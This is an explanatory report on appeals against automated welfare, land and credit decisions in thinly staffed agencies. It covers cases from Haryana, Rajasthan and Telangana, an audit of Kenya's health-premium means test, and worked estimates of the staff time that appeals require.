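# Appeals against AI-informed land, benefit and credit decisions where agencies have few staff

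## How automated decisions about land, benefits and credit are made, and what an appeal requires

Welfare agencies, land registries and lenders in many countries now use computer systems to help decide who gets a pension, a title or a loan. Sangri Devi, a blind 81-year-old woman in Rajasthan, India, lost her old-age pension of 750 rupees (about $9) a month in 2022, and nobody wrote to tell her. More than two years later, an activist looked up her case on a phone app and told her the pension had been stopped because she was recorded as dead, according to Pulitzer Center's *Companies Gain, Elders Lose* (2025).

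Rajasthan finds most dead pensioners by comparing its pension list with other official records. A decision to stop a pension because of such a match is AI-informed, meaning that it rests wholly or partly on automated matching, a statistical or machine-learning score, image analysis or a biometric check such as a fingerprint scan. An appeal is a request for someone with the power to change a decision to decide the case again. Automated systems can shut out people who meet the rules (wrongful exclusion) or let in people who do not (wrongful inclusion). Appeals mainly reveal wrongful exclusion, since hardly anyone appeals against money they should not have received. Agencies often automate because they have too few people to examine every case by hand, and the same shortage limits how many appeals they can hear.

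### From the stored record to the payment

The steps in an automated decision are easiest to follow in the Indian state of Haryana. It pays 2,750 rupees a month to people aged 60 or over if they and their spouse earn no more than 300,000 rupees a year. Since 2020 it has judged eligibility from a database of families called the Family ID. Pulitzer Center's *In India, an Algorithm Declares Them Dead* (2024) reconstructs how the database works from public documents.

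Automated decisions start with stored records, which can contain typing errors or be out of date. Data-entry operators in the villages typed in each family's proof of age, bank accounts and Aadhaar numbers (Aadhaar is India's twelve-digit identity number, linked to a person's fingerprints, face and irises). Officials in Rajasthan acknowledge that village staff sometimes enter the wrong Aadhaar number. Kanku Devi Bhil, a widow there, could not restart her pension because her husband, who died in 2018, still appeared in her household record.

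A central system then uses the Aadhaar number to look for the same person in registers of deaths, land, government jobs, electricity use and income tax. A match can copy an old mistake into a new file or attach one person's details to another. The Tribune's *Pension predicament* describes a Haryana man who lost his pension because he was listed as dead after his wife died. A local official blamed outdated Aadhaar details in the Family ID.

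If the registers have no income data for a family, officials visit. If the visit doesn't establish the family's income, software estimates it using what the state calls "logic-based" artificial intelligence. Daya Kor, a 64-year-old widow, lost her pension in March 2022 because the records put her income at 600,000 rupees a year. They listed the same income for her nine-year-old granddaughter. The state did not tell the reporters what formula it uses, or whether errors like this one came from typing or from the estimate.

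A rule turns the finding into an outcome. For example, a pension ends if the records show income above the limit or a death. Rules can also require records to be more consistent than they are. After 2022, Rajasthan began comparing Aadhaar, its own family database and its pension files, and pensioners ran into trouble over discrepancies that had no bearing on eligibility. Sangri Devi's papers give two birth dates, in 1944 and 1953, and either one makes her old enough for a pension.

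An official may have to approve an automated decision, but this review is often nominal. *A poor woman is declared rich, a living man dead*, by The Reporters' Collective, reports that officials in several Indian states said they reject anyone the algorithm marks as rich, because people hide their wealth. One argument for limiting local staff's discretion comes from B.K. Agarwal, a former director in Rajasthan's social justice department, who defended digital checks by saying that village workers have their own political leanings. But the state also faces pressure to remove beneficiaries. A senior official in its IT department said that a central government office asks every month how many fake beneficiaries the state has removed.

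The last step is getting the money to the recipient. When Rajasthan moved pensions from post offices to Aadhaar-linked bank accounts in 2015, it struck off thousands of people who had not enrolled or had no account.

In August 2023 Haryana's chief minister said that the state had halted 63,353 old-age pensions based on Family ID data, and that 44,050 of them, or 70 per cent, turned out to belong to eligible people. According to an official reply in the Haryana Assembly (2023), the state had also used the data to grant 39,175 old-age pensions on its own initiative since July 2022, after finding eligible people in the database and asking their consent.

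### Four kinds of system

Database matching compares a person's details with other official records and draws a conclusion from a match. Haryana and Rajasthan use it, as does South Africa's relief grant. Telangana used it too, and The Reporters' Collective's *AI series* reports that faulty citizen profiles in that system caused thousands of poor people to lose their subsidised food.

A proxy means test predicts a household's income or spending from traits that a visitor can see. Statisticians measure spending in a sample of households, fit a regression (the weighted sum of those traits that best matches the measured spending) and apply the weights to everybody else. An invented formula might start at 30 dollars a month per person, add 12 for a metal roof and 5 for each cow, and subtract 4 for each child. A family with a metal roof, one cow and three children then scores 35 and is ineligible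 if the limit is 34. The score would be the same if the father had fallen ill last month, because the formula has no term for illness. Appeals against exclusion are harder to handle under complex criteria like these than under clear ones, according to *Establish appeals and complaints mechanisms that support accountability*, guidance from ESCAP, the United Nations commission for Asia and the Pacific.

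Satellite image analysis classifies small squares of ground by the light they reflect. Healthy leaves reflect a lot of near-infrared light and little red, so software can estimate how well a crop is growing or whether someone has cleared trees. Lenders use these estimates to assess farmers who keep no accounts, and land registries use the images to draw boundaries. Cloud, a very small plot or wrong coordinates can give a farmer the score of somebody else's field.

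A biometric identity check compares a fingerprint, face or iris with a stored copy and accepts the person if the two are similar enough. A rejection means only that the match was not close enough. Neni Devi Jangid, who is over 70 and whose hands shake, could not pass the check, and Rajasthan's records then listed her as having left the state.

Many of these systems are simpler than current AI. Matching follows if-then rules, and a typical proxy means test is a regression that a spreadsheet could run. A person who is refused is in much the same position with either kind of system, because she cannot see the data or the formula and the official treats the result as settled. *Designing for Contestation* (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2021) describes a case in Houston, Texas, where a school district used a statistical rating of teachers' performance to end some contracts. Twelve teachers and their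 union persuaded a court that they had no meaningful way to challenge the ratings, because the company that designed the method kept it secret. *Balancing efficiency and public interest* (Nicolás and Sampaio, 2024) reports, from government audits, that automation at Brazil's national social security institute brought faster grants but also more automatic denials.

### What counts as a wrong decision

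*Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) distinguishes contesting a decision from what computer scientists call recourse. Recourse means telling a refused applicant what to change before she applies again, such as paying off a debt. It leaves the refusal itself unquestioned, while contesting the decision means asking whether the refusal was a mistake.

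In a loan decision, let *y* be 1 if the applicant would repay and 0 if she would not. Nobody can observe *y* in advance, so the lender estimates the probability of repayment from features *x*, such as income and debts, and lends if the estimate exceeds a threshold τ. In practice, it checks whether p̂(x̃) > τ, where x̃ is the version of *x* in its files and p̂ is the particular model it trained. A refusal can be wrong because the files are wrong, because the model is wrong, or because an applicant who looks like a bad risk would in fact have repaid.

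The applicant can appeal on several grounds. She can prove that an entry in her record is false, for instance that a court judgment belongs to someone with the same name. She can bring evidence about something the model never considered. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that an ideal predictor makes on average no more mistakes when it has more evidence, which is a reason to let her do so. Or she can show that equally good models disagree about her. Suppose a lender trained 100 models that differ only in arbitrary settings, and 70 refuse her while 30 accept. Whichever decision is right given her features, at least 30 of the models are wrong, so a model drawn at random has at least a 30 per cent chance of being wrong about her.

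Few applicants to a thinly staffed agency could use that last argument. Training the extra models is a burden, as Freiesleben and colleagues concede, and a database match involves no model to retrain. False entries and missing evidence matter far more here, and both require a person who will look at documents. An explanation of the score does not replace that person. Freiesleben and colleagues show that the usual kind of explanation ("you would have qualified with a higher income") can reveal that a model errs for someone similar, but that is too weak a ground for overturning the applicant's own decision.

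Under the definition in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026), an applicant's evidence of a serious possibility of error should be enough to trigger a review. The definition assumes a fully automated decision. If an official made the decision with the help of a score, the applicant also needs to know how the official used it.

The organisations that would have to run such reviews agree less. Lyons, Velloso and Miller (2021), in *Conceptualising Contestability*, analysed 65 submissions on Australia's proposed AI ethics framework and found no consensus on what contestability is. Submitters did agree that contestability protects individuals and needs the same processes as a challenge to a human decision.

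### Correction, complaint, appeal and court review

Daya Kor could have asked for a correction, made a complaint, appealed, or sought court review. A correction would have changed the income figure in the Family ID without deciding her pension again. A complaint would have concerned how the agency treated her, such as a late payment or an office that ignored her. An appeal would have asked someone with the power to restore the pension to decide the case again. If that person may take new evidence and judge the whole case anew, the result is a fresh decision. Court review would have asked a judge whether the agency acted lawfully. Lyons and colleagues explain in their paper on administrative law that an Australian court on this kind of review cannot grant the benefit itself, but can order the agency to decide again.

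Ram Chander and his wife Ompati, also in Haryana, lost their pensions in March 2022 because the Family ID listed them as dead. The state corrected that entry in July, but a second government database still listed them as dead, and their payments resumed only about six months after they had stopped. Officials told Daya Kor's son to bring an income certificate to correct the Family ID, but he needed the Family ID to get the certificate. Programmes often put all such requests into one "grievance" channel. *Grievance Redressal Mechanisms (GRM) in Social Protection Delivery Systems*, a World Bank presentation by Tesliuc and Guven, describes the usual steps as intake, investigation, resolution and feedback. An agency can complete all four without correcting the record that stopped a pension.

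### Six things a person needs

For a wrong refusal to end in a payment, a title or a loan, six things have to happen.

1. The person learns of the decision. Sangri Devi's family went more than two years without knowing the reason for hers.
2. She understands it well enough to answer it. She need not grasp the whole system: *Towards Meaningful Transparency in Civic AI Systems* (2025) makes the point that people can contest a decision without fully understanding how it came about. She does need the fact on which it turned.
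3. She reaches someone. The family of Dhuli Chand, a Haryana man of 102 whom the records listed as dead, went to the district offices at least ten times, and he went along on five of those trips.
4. She presents evidence. Kanku Devi Bhil needed a death certificate for her husband from an office 25 kilometres away, and she cannot walk.
5. Someone with power to change the decision hears her. Pani Devi, an elected village head in Rajasthan, said that once a pension was cancelled she had "little to no power", even with the rightful claimant standing before her.
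6. The remedy comes in time. Dapu Devi, another Rajasthan pensioner whom the records listed as dead, died before she received any arrears.

*Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) similarly lists clear notice, easy filing, an impartial reviewer with access to the relevant information, fixed timelines and a remedy.

Only people who get past one step can attempt the next, so the chances multiply. If 80 per cent succeed at each step, 26 per cent (0.8⁶) succeed at all six. Of 1,000 people wrongly cut off, 800 would learn of it, 640 understand it, 512 reach someone, 410 present evidence, 328 get a hearing from someone with authority and 262 receive the remedy in time. The agency counts only the cases it heard, so it would report a success rate of 80 per cent (262 of 328). Making one step perfect would raise the overall success rate to only 33 per cent. For 80 per cent to succeed overall, every step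 would have to work for more than 96 per cent of those who reach it.

The 80 per cent is an assumption, and real failures cluster, because a person with no phone, little schooling and a long journey is likely to fail at more than one step. Help also tends to cover several steps at once. *Understanding Contestability on the Margins* (Karusala, Upadhyay and colleagues, 2024) draws on interviews with people who sought land deeds near Chennai, in southern India, and housing assistance near Boston. Neither process used algorithms. Near Chennai, applicants lost wages to travel, officials sometimes claimed never to have received their papers, and women from the Irula community said they could not speak "well or courageously" to officials. Workers from a local charity prepared the applications, went with people to meetings and chased replies. Near Boston, one woman won her appeal with a case manager's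 help but still did not know why the authority had refused her.

### Thin capacity

An agency has thin capacity when it has too few staff, offices, vehicles or reliable records for the number of cases it must decide. Dasgupta and Kapur (2020), in *The Political Economy of Bureaucratic Overload*, surveyed rural development officials across India and had them record how they spent their days. Officials with fewer resources ran programmes worse, plausibly because they had too little time to manage them. Politicians underinvested where it was less clear who would take responsibility for the results.

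The useful measure for appeals is the number of cases per person who can decide them. The block (a subdivision of a district) that Karusala and colleagues studied has about 211,000 inhabitants, and requests for land deeds there go through a few revenue officers in turn. In Rajasthan, about 7.76 million pensioners proved their eligibility digitally between November 2024 and April 2025, and more than 1.3 million did not. An official making ten home visits a day for 250 working days would see 2,500 people a year, so visiting 1.3 million people would take 520 officials a full year.

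An appeal can also require travel and documents. Village officials in Rajasthan sent people with mismatched data to the state capital, a journey of more than 200 kilometres for many. Neni Devi Jangid has five identity documents, with years of birth ranging from 1944 to 1953. India made birth registration compulsory only in 1969, so an official trying to settle her age might find no better record.

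Agencies can reduce delays without adding staff. Ford School's *Rethinking bureaucracy* describes PayDash, an app that rearranged information the Indian government already held so that local officials could see which wage payments awaited action. Payments sped up with no new staff or money. An office could list its overdue appeals in the same way, but staff would still have to make any home visits.

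### ILO Recommendation 202

The International Labour Organization, the United Nations agency for work and social security, offers governments non-binding guidance on welfare benefits in its *Recommendation Concerning National Floors of Social Protection* (2012), usually known as Recommendation 202. Under paragraph 7, national law should specify complaint and appeal procedures that are "impartial, transparent, effective, simple, rapid, accessible and inexpensive", and free to the applicant.

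The ILO Social Protection Spotlight brief *Complaint and appeals mechanisms* (2021) recommends that agencies give written reasons and the legal basis for a decision. Review should normally begin inside the administration, with a further appeal to an independent body, and whoever decides the case should have the authority to impose a remedy. States should also support people while their claims are pending. Bulgaria, for example, pays a temporary basic pension to claimants awaiting a ruling on their degree of disability.

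Only about 40 per cent of the 114 countries that answered a 2019 ILO survey reported that access to claims procedures was free. Even when an appeal is free, people can face other costs. Sangri Devi's family, for example, paid a kiosk 260 rupees, over a third of a month's pension, for her yearly online verification. According to the brief, many social assistance programmes are based only on policy documents, so a refused applicant has little law to invoke. ESCAP's guidance also calls for appeals to be handled by people who do not run the scheme, which a district with a single welfare officer cannot arrange without outside help.

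Recommendation 202 covers only social security and has no provision on automated decisions. A farmer contesting a lender's refusal or a registry's boundary error has to rely on banking rules, land law or data protection rights.

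## Estimating how many decisions will be wrong and how many appeals staff can handle

An agency planning an appeal system has to estimate how many people it will wrongly refuse or overcharge, how many of them will appeal, and how many cases its staff can decide again. Good evidence on the first number comes from Kenya's public health insurance, where reporters rebuilt the formula that sets premiums and tested it on households whose spending a national survey had measured.

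### How Kenya calculates a premium

The Social Health Authority (SHA), which runs the insurance, replaced an older fund in October 2024. Employers deduct 2.75 per cent of salaried workers' gross pay. The other 83 per cent of the workforce have no reliable income records, according to the Kenyan publication The Elephant. SHA predicts their income with a proxy means test and charges them 2.75 per cent of it, with a minimum of 300 shillings (about $2.30) a month. By March 2026 SHA had 12.6 million informal-sector members, not counting their dependants, according to allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026), a guide by the fact-checking group Africa Check.

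The registration form asks about walls, toilets and drinking water, and whether the household owns a radio or a bicycle. Community health promoters, who are government volunteers, help many people fill it in on a phone. The form then returns the sum to pay. Behind it is a regression on 43 traits:

ln(c) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + b₄₃x₄₃

Here c is the household's spending per person, each x is a trait and each b is the weight for that trait. The model predicts spending because people report what they spend more accurately than what they earn. The weights come from a 2021 survey of 17,000 households, with one set for towns and another for the countryside. Taking the logarithm stops a few very rich households from dominating the fit and makes each trait change the estimate by a percentage. If a phone had a weight of 0.1, owning one would raise any household's estimate by about 10.5 per cent.

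Africa Uncensored's *SHA's flawed AI system overcharges those with least* (2026) converts the weights into shillings for an illustrative couple who grow maize in rural Murang'a and have had a bad harvest. Owning their home adds 3,287 shillings to the estimate, a phone adds 2,970 and electricity adds 2,139, while the iron roof takes off 1,710. The model predicts an income of 18,500 shillings, but the couple earn 11,000. They therefore owe 509 shillings a month instead of the 303 they would owe on their real income.

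### How reporters tested the model

The government published a formula in March 2024 but did not say which household traits it used. Lighthouse Reports' *How Kenya Used a Predictive Algorithm to Transfer Health Costs* (2026) describes how that newsroom, Africa Uncensored and The Guardian obtained the list through an access-to-information request filed in August 2025. SHA did not answer until Kenya's Ombudsman ordered it to. In November it released the list of traits and the regression formula, but not the weights.

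The reporters then estimated the weights themselves by fitting the regression to 80 per cent of the households in the same 2021 survey. They used it to predict the spending of the remaining 20 per cent, to see how the model would do with new applicants. R-squared, the share of the variation in spending that the traits account for, was 0.66 in towns and 0.46 in the countryside. Lighthouse Reports notes that these values are similar to those of proxy means tests in other countries.

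With an R-squared of 0.46, a model based on a questionnaire about things like roofs and toilets still makes many individual errors. It placed 39 per cent of the poorest 40 per cent of households outside that group. Picking 40 per cent of households at random would have missed 60 per cent of them. Among the poorest quarter, the model missed more than half.

The model overestimated the spending of 80 per cent of the very poorest households and got 16 per cent right. It underestimated the spending of more than 60 per cent of the richest. Fewer than 80 per cent of the very poorest pay too much, though, because a household pays more than the 300-shilling minimum only if its predicted income passes about 10,900 shillings a month.

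Poor families are more likely to be wrongly classed as not poor if they have electricity, a head who finished secondary school, mostly female members or a home in a richer county. One young woman surveyed in Meru County lives alone, walks four kilometres to work as a farmhand and eats less than she would like. The model estimated her income at nearly twice its real level, partly because she has wooden walls and electricity and finished high school. Correcting her form would not help, because every answer on it is true. She needs an appeal in which someone can look at her actual earnings.

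The audit's exact percentages could differ in practice. SHA may have adjusted its model after fitting it and not disclosed the change. The reporters also tested the model on answers that trained interviewers collected, while real applicants fill in the form themselves and may make mistakes or understate what they own. SHA says it takes some answers from government databases to prevent this. But the pattern of overestimating the poor and underestimating the rich follows from the method.

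### Why regression errs most at the extremes

Regression picks the weights that make the sum of squared errors across the survey as small as possible. Let y be a household's actual log spending, ŷ the prediction and e the error, so that y = ŷ + e. With these weights the errors are uncorrelated with the predictions, so the covariance of ŷ and y equals the variance of ŷ. R-squared is the variance of ŷ divided by the variance of y, so a straight line fitted to the predictions against actual log spending has a slope of exactly R-squared. If a household's log spending is some distance below the average, its prediction will typically be only R-squared times that distance below.

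Suppose typical spending is 10,000 shillings and a very poor rural household spends 3,000. With an R-squared of 0.46, the typical prediction for such a household is about 5,700 shillings, nearly twice what it actually spends. With the urban R-squared of 0.66, the prediction is about 4,500. For a rural household that spends 30,000 shillings, the typical prediction is about 16,600.

The poorest households are often poor partly because of an illness or a lost job. The formula ignores these events, so its predictions for these households stay near the average for families with similar homes. A better survey or more questions would reduce these errors, but any model with an R-squared below 1 will make them.

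### A design that relied on appeals

The people who built the Kenyan test knew about this pattern. David Khaoya, a health economist who worked on the early design, told the reporters that the government had to choose between assessing the poor correctly and assessing the rich correctly, and it chose the rich. He reasoned that a poor person who gets a high bill can appeal, while a rich person who gets a low bill will never ask for a higher one.

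The argument is sound but incomplete. It makes the poorest households responsible for correcting the model's errors, and it works only if they appeal and staff are available to hear them. A government that makes this choice should expect more appeals than one that sets the threshold the other way, and needs enough staff to handle them.

IDinsight, a consultancy that SHA hired to evaluate the model, warned in a report just before the launch that the model was "inequitable, particularly for low-income households". The survey had too many middle-income households and very few from the poorest areas, and it predated several economic shocks. Because no newer national data was available, the consultants proposed adjustments and advised SHA to create a way for people to contest unfair predictions.

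They expected the adjustments to improve predictions for low-income households by 7 per cent. When Lighthouse Reports tested the adjustments on the 2021 survey, the adjusted model put 47 per cent of households in the correct band, against 54 per cent for the original. IDinsight had collected its own data, so the two tests used different households and both results could be right. Either way, adjusting the model would not have removed the need for appeals.

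### SHA's defence and its appeal route

In a statement on 6 May 2026, SHA responded to the investigation by arguing that the old fund was harder on the poor, because its flat charge of 500 shillings took 5 per cent of an income of 10,000. According to Nairobi Leo, SHA said that it groups households into bands and charges the lowest rate in each, and that this protects people whose income the model has overestimated. According to People Daily's *SHA defends AI means testing system after exposé* (2026), SHA also said that some of the questions were about future modelling and did not affect current premiums.

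According to the statement, as reported in *SHA defends means-testing tool amid scrutiny over healthcare premiums* (Nyambura, 2026), SHA assesses 92 per cent of informal-sector households at 850 shillings a month or less. About 45 per cent fall between 300 and 500 shillings and 47 per cent between 501 and 850.

These figures show that most bills are low by national standards, but not that they are correct. A household that should pay 300 shillings but is billed 650 counts among the 92 per cent. Grace, a health promoter in a poor part of Nairobi, told the reporters that most people she registers are billed 650 shillings, which can be 10 per cent or more of income for a family below the poverty line. To answer the audit, SHA would have to measure the actual spending of a sample of households and compare it with their bills.

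SHA also said that anyone who disagrees can appeal. According to K24 Digital's *How to appeal SHA contributions using your phone*, the member dials a short code on any phone, enters a national ID number and chooses "Contributions Appeal". Members can do this without an internet connection or a trip to an office. Kenya's *Social Health Insurance Act* (2023) also provides for a Dispute Resolution Tribunal.

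It is less clear what happens after someone submits an appeal. *Jua Kali Kenyans paying Sh600 to SHA* (Muchangi, 2025) reported in January 2025 that SHA typically did not consider appeals below 1,000 shillings. (*Jua kali* is the Kenyan term for informal work.) If that threshold still applied in May 2026, the 92 per cent of households with bills of 850 shillings or less had no real way to appeal. But SHA's statement invited any member to request a review and promised a prompt response, so SHA may have dropped the threshold.

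The investigation documents one appeal, by Florence Atieno of Nairobi's Huruma district, who struggled to pay her premium while pregnant. She used the automated appeal line, which turned her down without giving a reason. SHA's statement, as Nairobi Leo reported it, did not include the number of appeals or the share that succeeded. Without those two numbers, nobody outside SHA can tell whether the appeals Khaoya counted on are correcting the model's errors.

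### A workload formula

An agency can estimate its own workload before it launches a system. The time it needs to clear its appeals is

months = (number of appeals × hours per appeal) ÷ staff hours per month

People also appeal when the agency was right to refuse them. If the agency wrongly refuses W people and rightly refuses R, and shares a and b of these groups respectively appeal, the number of appeals is aW + bR.

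A hypothetical welfare agency has 500,000 applicants, of whom 200,000 are eligible, and enough money for 200,000 people. It uses a proxy means test as accurate as the Kenyan one, which wrongly excludes 39 per cent of eligible applicants, or 78,000 people. Their places go to 78,000 ineligible applicants, and the agency rightly refuses the other 222,000. Its 20 officers can spend a total of 3,000 hours a month on appeals.

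If 10 per cent of the 78,000 people who were wrongly refused appeal, along with 5 per cent of those rightly refused, the agency will receive 7,800 and 11,100 appeals respectively, or 18,900 in total. Reviewing each case at a desk for half an hour would take 9,450 hours, or about 3 months of work for all 20 officers. A four-hour field visit for each case, including travel, would take 75,600 hours, or about 25 months. Even if the officers decided every appeal correctly, they would help only 7,800 of the 78,000 people wrongly refused.

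Finishing the visits in three months would take 168 officers. If the agency reassessed everyone each year, 20 officers could make 9,000 visits a year against 18,900 new appeals, so the backlog would grow by 9,900 cases a year.

The table below changes one assumption at a time. The last column assumes that reviewers make no mistakes.

| Assumption changed | Appeals | Months of desk reviews | Months of field visits | Wrongly refused people still excluded |
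|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18,900 | 3.2 | 25 | 70,200 |
| 20% of the wrongly refused appeal | 26,700 | 4.5 | 36 | 62,400 |
| 50% of the wrongly refused appeal | 50,100 | 8.4 | 67 | 39,000 |
| 10% of the rightly refused appeal | 30,000 | 5.0 | 40 | 70,200 |
| 40 officers | 18,900 | 1.6 | 13 | 70,200 |
| Half as many wrong refusals | 16,950 | 2.8 | 23 | 35,100 |

The time spent on each case matters most to the officers, since a visit takes eight times as long as a desk review, while the error rate matters most to the people refused. Halving the error rate shortens the queue by only a tenth, because the rightly refused still appeal, but it cuts the number of people wrongly excluded from 70,200 to 35,100. To do nearly as well through appeals alone, the agency would have to persuade half of all the wrongly refused to appeal, and officers would then need five and a half years to visit them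 all.

A desk review takes little staff time, but it may miss the error, because an officer who rereads the same 43 answers will get the same score. The review helps only if the applicant can send in something new, such as a letter from a clinic or a former employer. If desk reviews caught half the errors, they would help 3,900 people. An agency could also review every case at a desk and visit only the third of applicants whose cases remained doubtful. That would take about 34,650 hours, or 11 to 12 months.

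Kenya's numbers are far larger. If 1 per cent of SHA's 12.6 million informal-sector members appealed, the authority would have 126,000 cases. Desk reviews would occupy 35 officers for a full year at 1,800 working hours each, and field visits would occupy 280. Kenya also has roughly 100,000 community health promoters, who could make those visits instead. Shared equally, the visits would take each promoter about five hours in total.

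An earlier subsidy for poor households suggests that this would be harder than the arithmetic implies. KEMRI-Wellcome's *Identifying the Poor for Health Insurance Subsidies* (2024) found that counties relied on health volunteers and village elders working with paper lists, which caused delays and mistakes, and that local politicians influenced who got on the lists. The programme enrolled 882,291 households, but only 48 per cent completed the fingerprint registration they needed. For *Poverty is a social issue, not a mathematical problem*, Maritim, Mbau and colleagues interviewed 23 officials and others involved in the programme and concluded that its community health workers had too few resources. Some people they consulted also worried that SHA's test would exclude poor families and miss what local people understand by poverty. Promoters could collect evidence for an appeal, but they would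 need training, paid time and protection from local pressure.

### How many wronged people appeal

The 10 per cent in the example is an assumption. SHA has the figures to replace it for Kenya, since its phone line could count appeals, but did not include them in its defence of the test. The available evidence is indirect and suggests that many people who cannot afford their premium simply don't pay.

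Nation's *The good, the bad and SHA* reports that nearly a year after the launch, 4.5 million people had completed the means test and fewer than a million were paying the premium it set. By March 2026 the scheme had 4.78 million active contributors, and 4.2 million of its members were in salaried jobs. If all the salaried members were paying, only about 580,000 of the 12.6 million informal-sector members were, or fewer than one in 20. Capital FM's *Only 1 in 6 SHA members actively contributing despite 32m registration* (2026) gives a similar total for July, about five million contributors. Its one-in-six figure overstates the shortfall because the 32 million registrations include children and other dependants.

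People also miss payments for reasons other than a wrong assessment. Four out of five members who owed the old fund a flat 500 shillings, which no formula had set, did not pay every month either. Brian Lishenga, who chairs an association of private hospitals, blames free primary care, which requires only registration, and argues that many people sensibly wait until they need a hospital before they contribute. Non-payment therefore can't be used to count wrong assessments, but it does show how easily a person can leave the system without appealing.

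The reporters' interviews suggest why people might not appeal. Peter Otieno, a construction worker in Kisumu, said SHA wanted 6,000 shillings from him "based on some calculation I don't understand". Peris Nduta, who washes clothes for a living, learned what her premium was while in hospital with a badly broken leg. She had to pay the full year's premium of 7,800 shillings before an operation, and asked friends for money. James Mutua, a mechanic in Nairobi, could not get through the means test, so he had no assessment to appeal against. In the earlier subsidy programme, many households did not know they were enrolled, and the counties that nominated them never heard who had been accepted.

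Appeals can also arrive in very large numbers, as they have for South Africa's relief grant, so an agency should not assume a low appeal rate. It can run a trial in a few districts before launch, count the appeals, and use the result in the formula instead of the guess.

### Why the success rate does not measure the error rate

An agency that uses the success rate of appeals to measure how often it is wrong can overestimate its error rate. In the invented agency, 78,000 of the 300,000 refusals are wrong, or 26 per cent. With perfect reviewers, 7,800 of the 18,900 appeals succeed, or 41 per cent. The success rate is higher because people who were wrongly refused are twice as likely to appeal as those who were rightly refused.

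The success rate can also fall far below the error rate. If only 2 per cent of the people wrongly refused lodge an appeal, perhaps because they are poorer and live further from an office, there are 12,660 appeals and the success rate is 12 per cent. If 10 per cent appeal but the reviewers miss half the errors, it is 21 per cent. The agency has wrongly refused the same 78,000 people in every case. An official who saw the 12 per cent figure might conclude that the test was working well, when in fact few of the people it had wronged were appealing.

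Successful appeals give a minimum for the number of wrong decisions. If 7,800 people win their appeals and the reviewers are right, the agency made at least 7,800 mistakes. To estimate the total, it has to check a random sample of refusals, including those that nobody appealed.

Limits on who may appeal distort the success rate further. If SHA still turned away appeals against bills below 1,000 shillings, its success rate would cover only the 7.5 per cent of households with higher bills. It would leave out a family that owed 300 shillings but was billed 650.

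## Checking a case before support is cut off

When software flags a household as ineligible, an agency can stop support at once and restore it if the household appeals and wins, or it can warn the household, check the facts and stop support only if the flag proves right. Stopping first takes less staff time, partly because many people who wrongly lose support never appeal. Telangana, a southern Indian state of more than 30 million people, stopped support first, cancelling more than 1.8 million food ration cards without notice.

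### How Samagra Vedika links records

A Telangana family qualifies for a ration card, which entitles it to cheap or free rice, if it earns less than 150,000 rupees a year in the countryside or 200,000 in a town. It must also own no four-wheeled vehicle, have nobody in a regular job and run no shop or similar business. Officials used to check these points by visiting applicants and reading their documents. In 2016 the state gave them a computer system, Samagra Vedika, which it had first built for the Hyderabad police. According to Pulitzer Center's *How an Algorithm Denied Food to Thousands of Poor in India’s Telangana* (2024), the system draws on up to 30 government databases and marks a claimant as ineligible if it matches them closely enough to a disqualifying record, such as a car registration.

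The databases spell names and addresses in different ways, so the software has to estimate which records belong to the same person. Amnesty International (2024) explains this technique, called entity resolution. The software first cleans the records and discards pairs that plainly belong to different people, so that it doesn't have to compare every record with every other. It then scores how similar the remaining pairs are. Telangana appears to use names, addresses, dates of birth, phone numbers and fathers' names. Finally, the software groups the records it classifies as belonging to one person.

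Someone has to choose the cutoff score for a match. A low cutoff wrongly links more strangers, while a high one misses more claimants who do own cars. Amnesty International argues that the state has a financial reason to prefer a low cutoff, since the system must find enough ineligible claimants to justify its price. Nobody outside the project knows which cutoff Telangana chose. The state refused to release the code because the vendor, Posidex, had rights over it. Amnesty International spent a year trying to audit the company's general matching software instead, but could not afford access.

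### Bismillah Bee and the car

Bismillah Bee, a 67-year-old widow in Hyderabad, peels garlic for a living and shares three rooms with 12 relatives. The state cancelled her ration card in 2016. She applied for a new one, and officials took four years to refuse it, saying her husband owned a car. Her husband, Syed Ali, pulled a rickshaw and was dying of mouth cancer. Software had wrongly linked him to a car owner called Syed Hyder Ali.

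With help from ASEEM, a local charity, Bee traced the car's registration number and its real owner. Officials accepted that the match was wrong, then told her that her family earned too much. That was also untrue, and nobody had visited her home.

State rules still required a physical check, but officials had to supply reasons and evidence only when they disagreed with the software's result. The household also had to prove that it did not own a car, much as people in Australia's automated debt scheme had to disprove debts that software had calculated. Bee could prove this only by finding a stranger's vehicle record, which the state already held.

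An agency can look up a registration number in minutes, so it makes sense for the agency to prove any fact that comes from its own registers. A household is better placed to give evidence about casual earnings. If the agency's first reason fails, it should have to prove the next one before acting on it. Otherwise a family can win its dispute about the car and still go without rice, as Bee did.

### The cancellations and the court order

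The state cancelled 1,861,171 ration cards between 2014 and 2019 and rejected 142,086 new applications. It dated 1.17 million of the cancellations to 2014 in an affidavit reported in The Caravan's *Cancelled ration cards deprived Telangana’s poor of food rations amid lockdown* (2020). The state was replacing its old cards and removing duplicates that year, and Samagra Vedika was not in use until two years later. At most about 690,000 cancellations can therefore involve the algorithm, including 521,000 in 2016.

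An official told The Caravan that the law required a notice to each family, but that sending so many was "not practical". The official said families would learn from the shopkeeper that their card no longer worked and come to the office, where staff would restore genuine cases. Fatima Begum's family learned in 2019 that their card had been cancelled, which the state said happened in 2016. The state said she had not collected rations for six months. Her son said they had tried, but the shop's machine did not accept their fingerprints.

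S.Q. Masood, an activist with ASEEM, took the state to court in April 2020. The Telangana High Court ordered new ration cards for everyone whose card the state had cancelled without notice, but by August two families named in the order had received nothing. The court later dismissed the case because the pandemic lockdown had ended. On 27 April 2022, in *S Q Masood vs State Of Telangana* (2022), the Supreme Court of India ordered a field verification of all cards cancelled under a 2016 central government directive and told the state to consider card holders' objections "without undue delay". *You Cannot Cancel Before Verification* (Chowdhury, 2022) quotes the court as saying that a case about food rations "is not a luxury litigation". The state's lawyer had defended the cancellations as part of a national exercise, but Deccan Herald reports that the court thought the state should have been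 more cautious.

### What the re-verification found

By July 2022, about three months after the order, the state had received 491,899 applications for verification. It had processed 205,734 and approved 15,471 of those, or 7.5 per cent. The Reporters' Collective says that Telangana wrongly denied food to over 15,000 people. The number is probably higher, because each card covers a family.

Only about a quarter of the 1.9 million cards in the court case led to an application, so the 7.5 per cent is not the error rate for all the cancellations. Some of the approved families may also have become poorer since 2016. If the rate held for the other applications, about 37,000 families would qualify.

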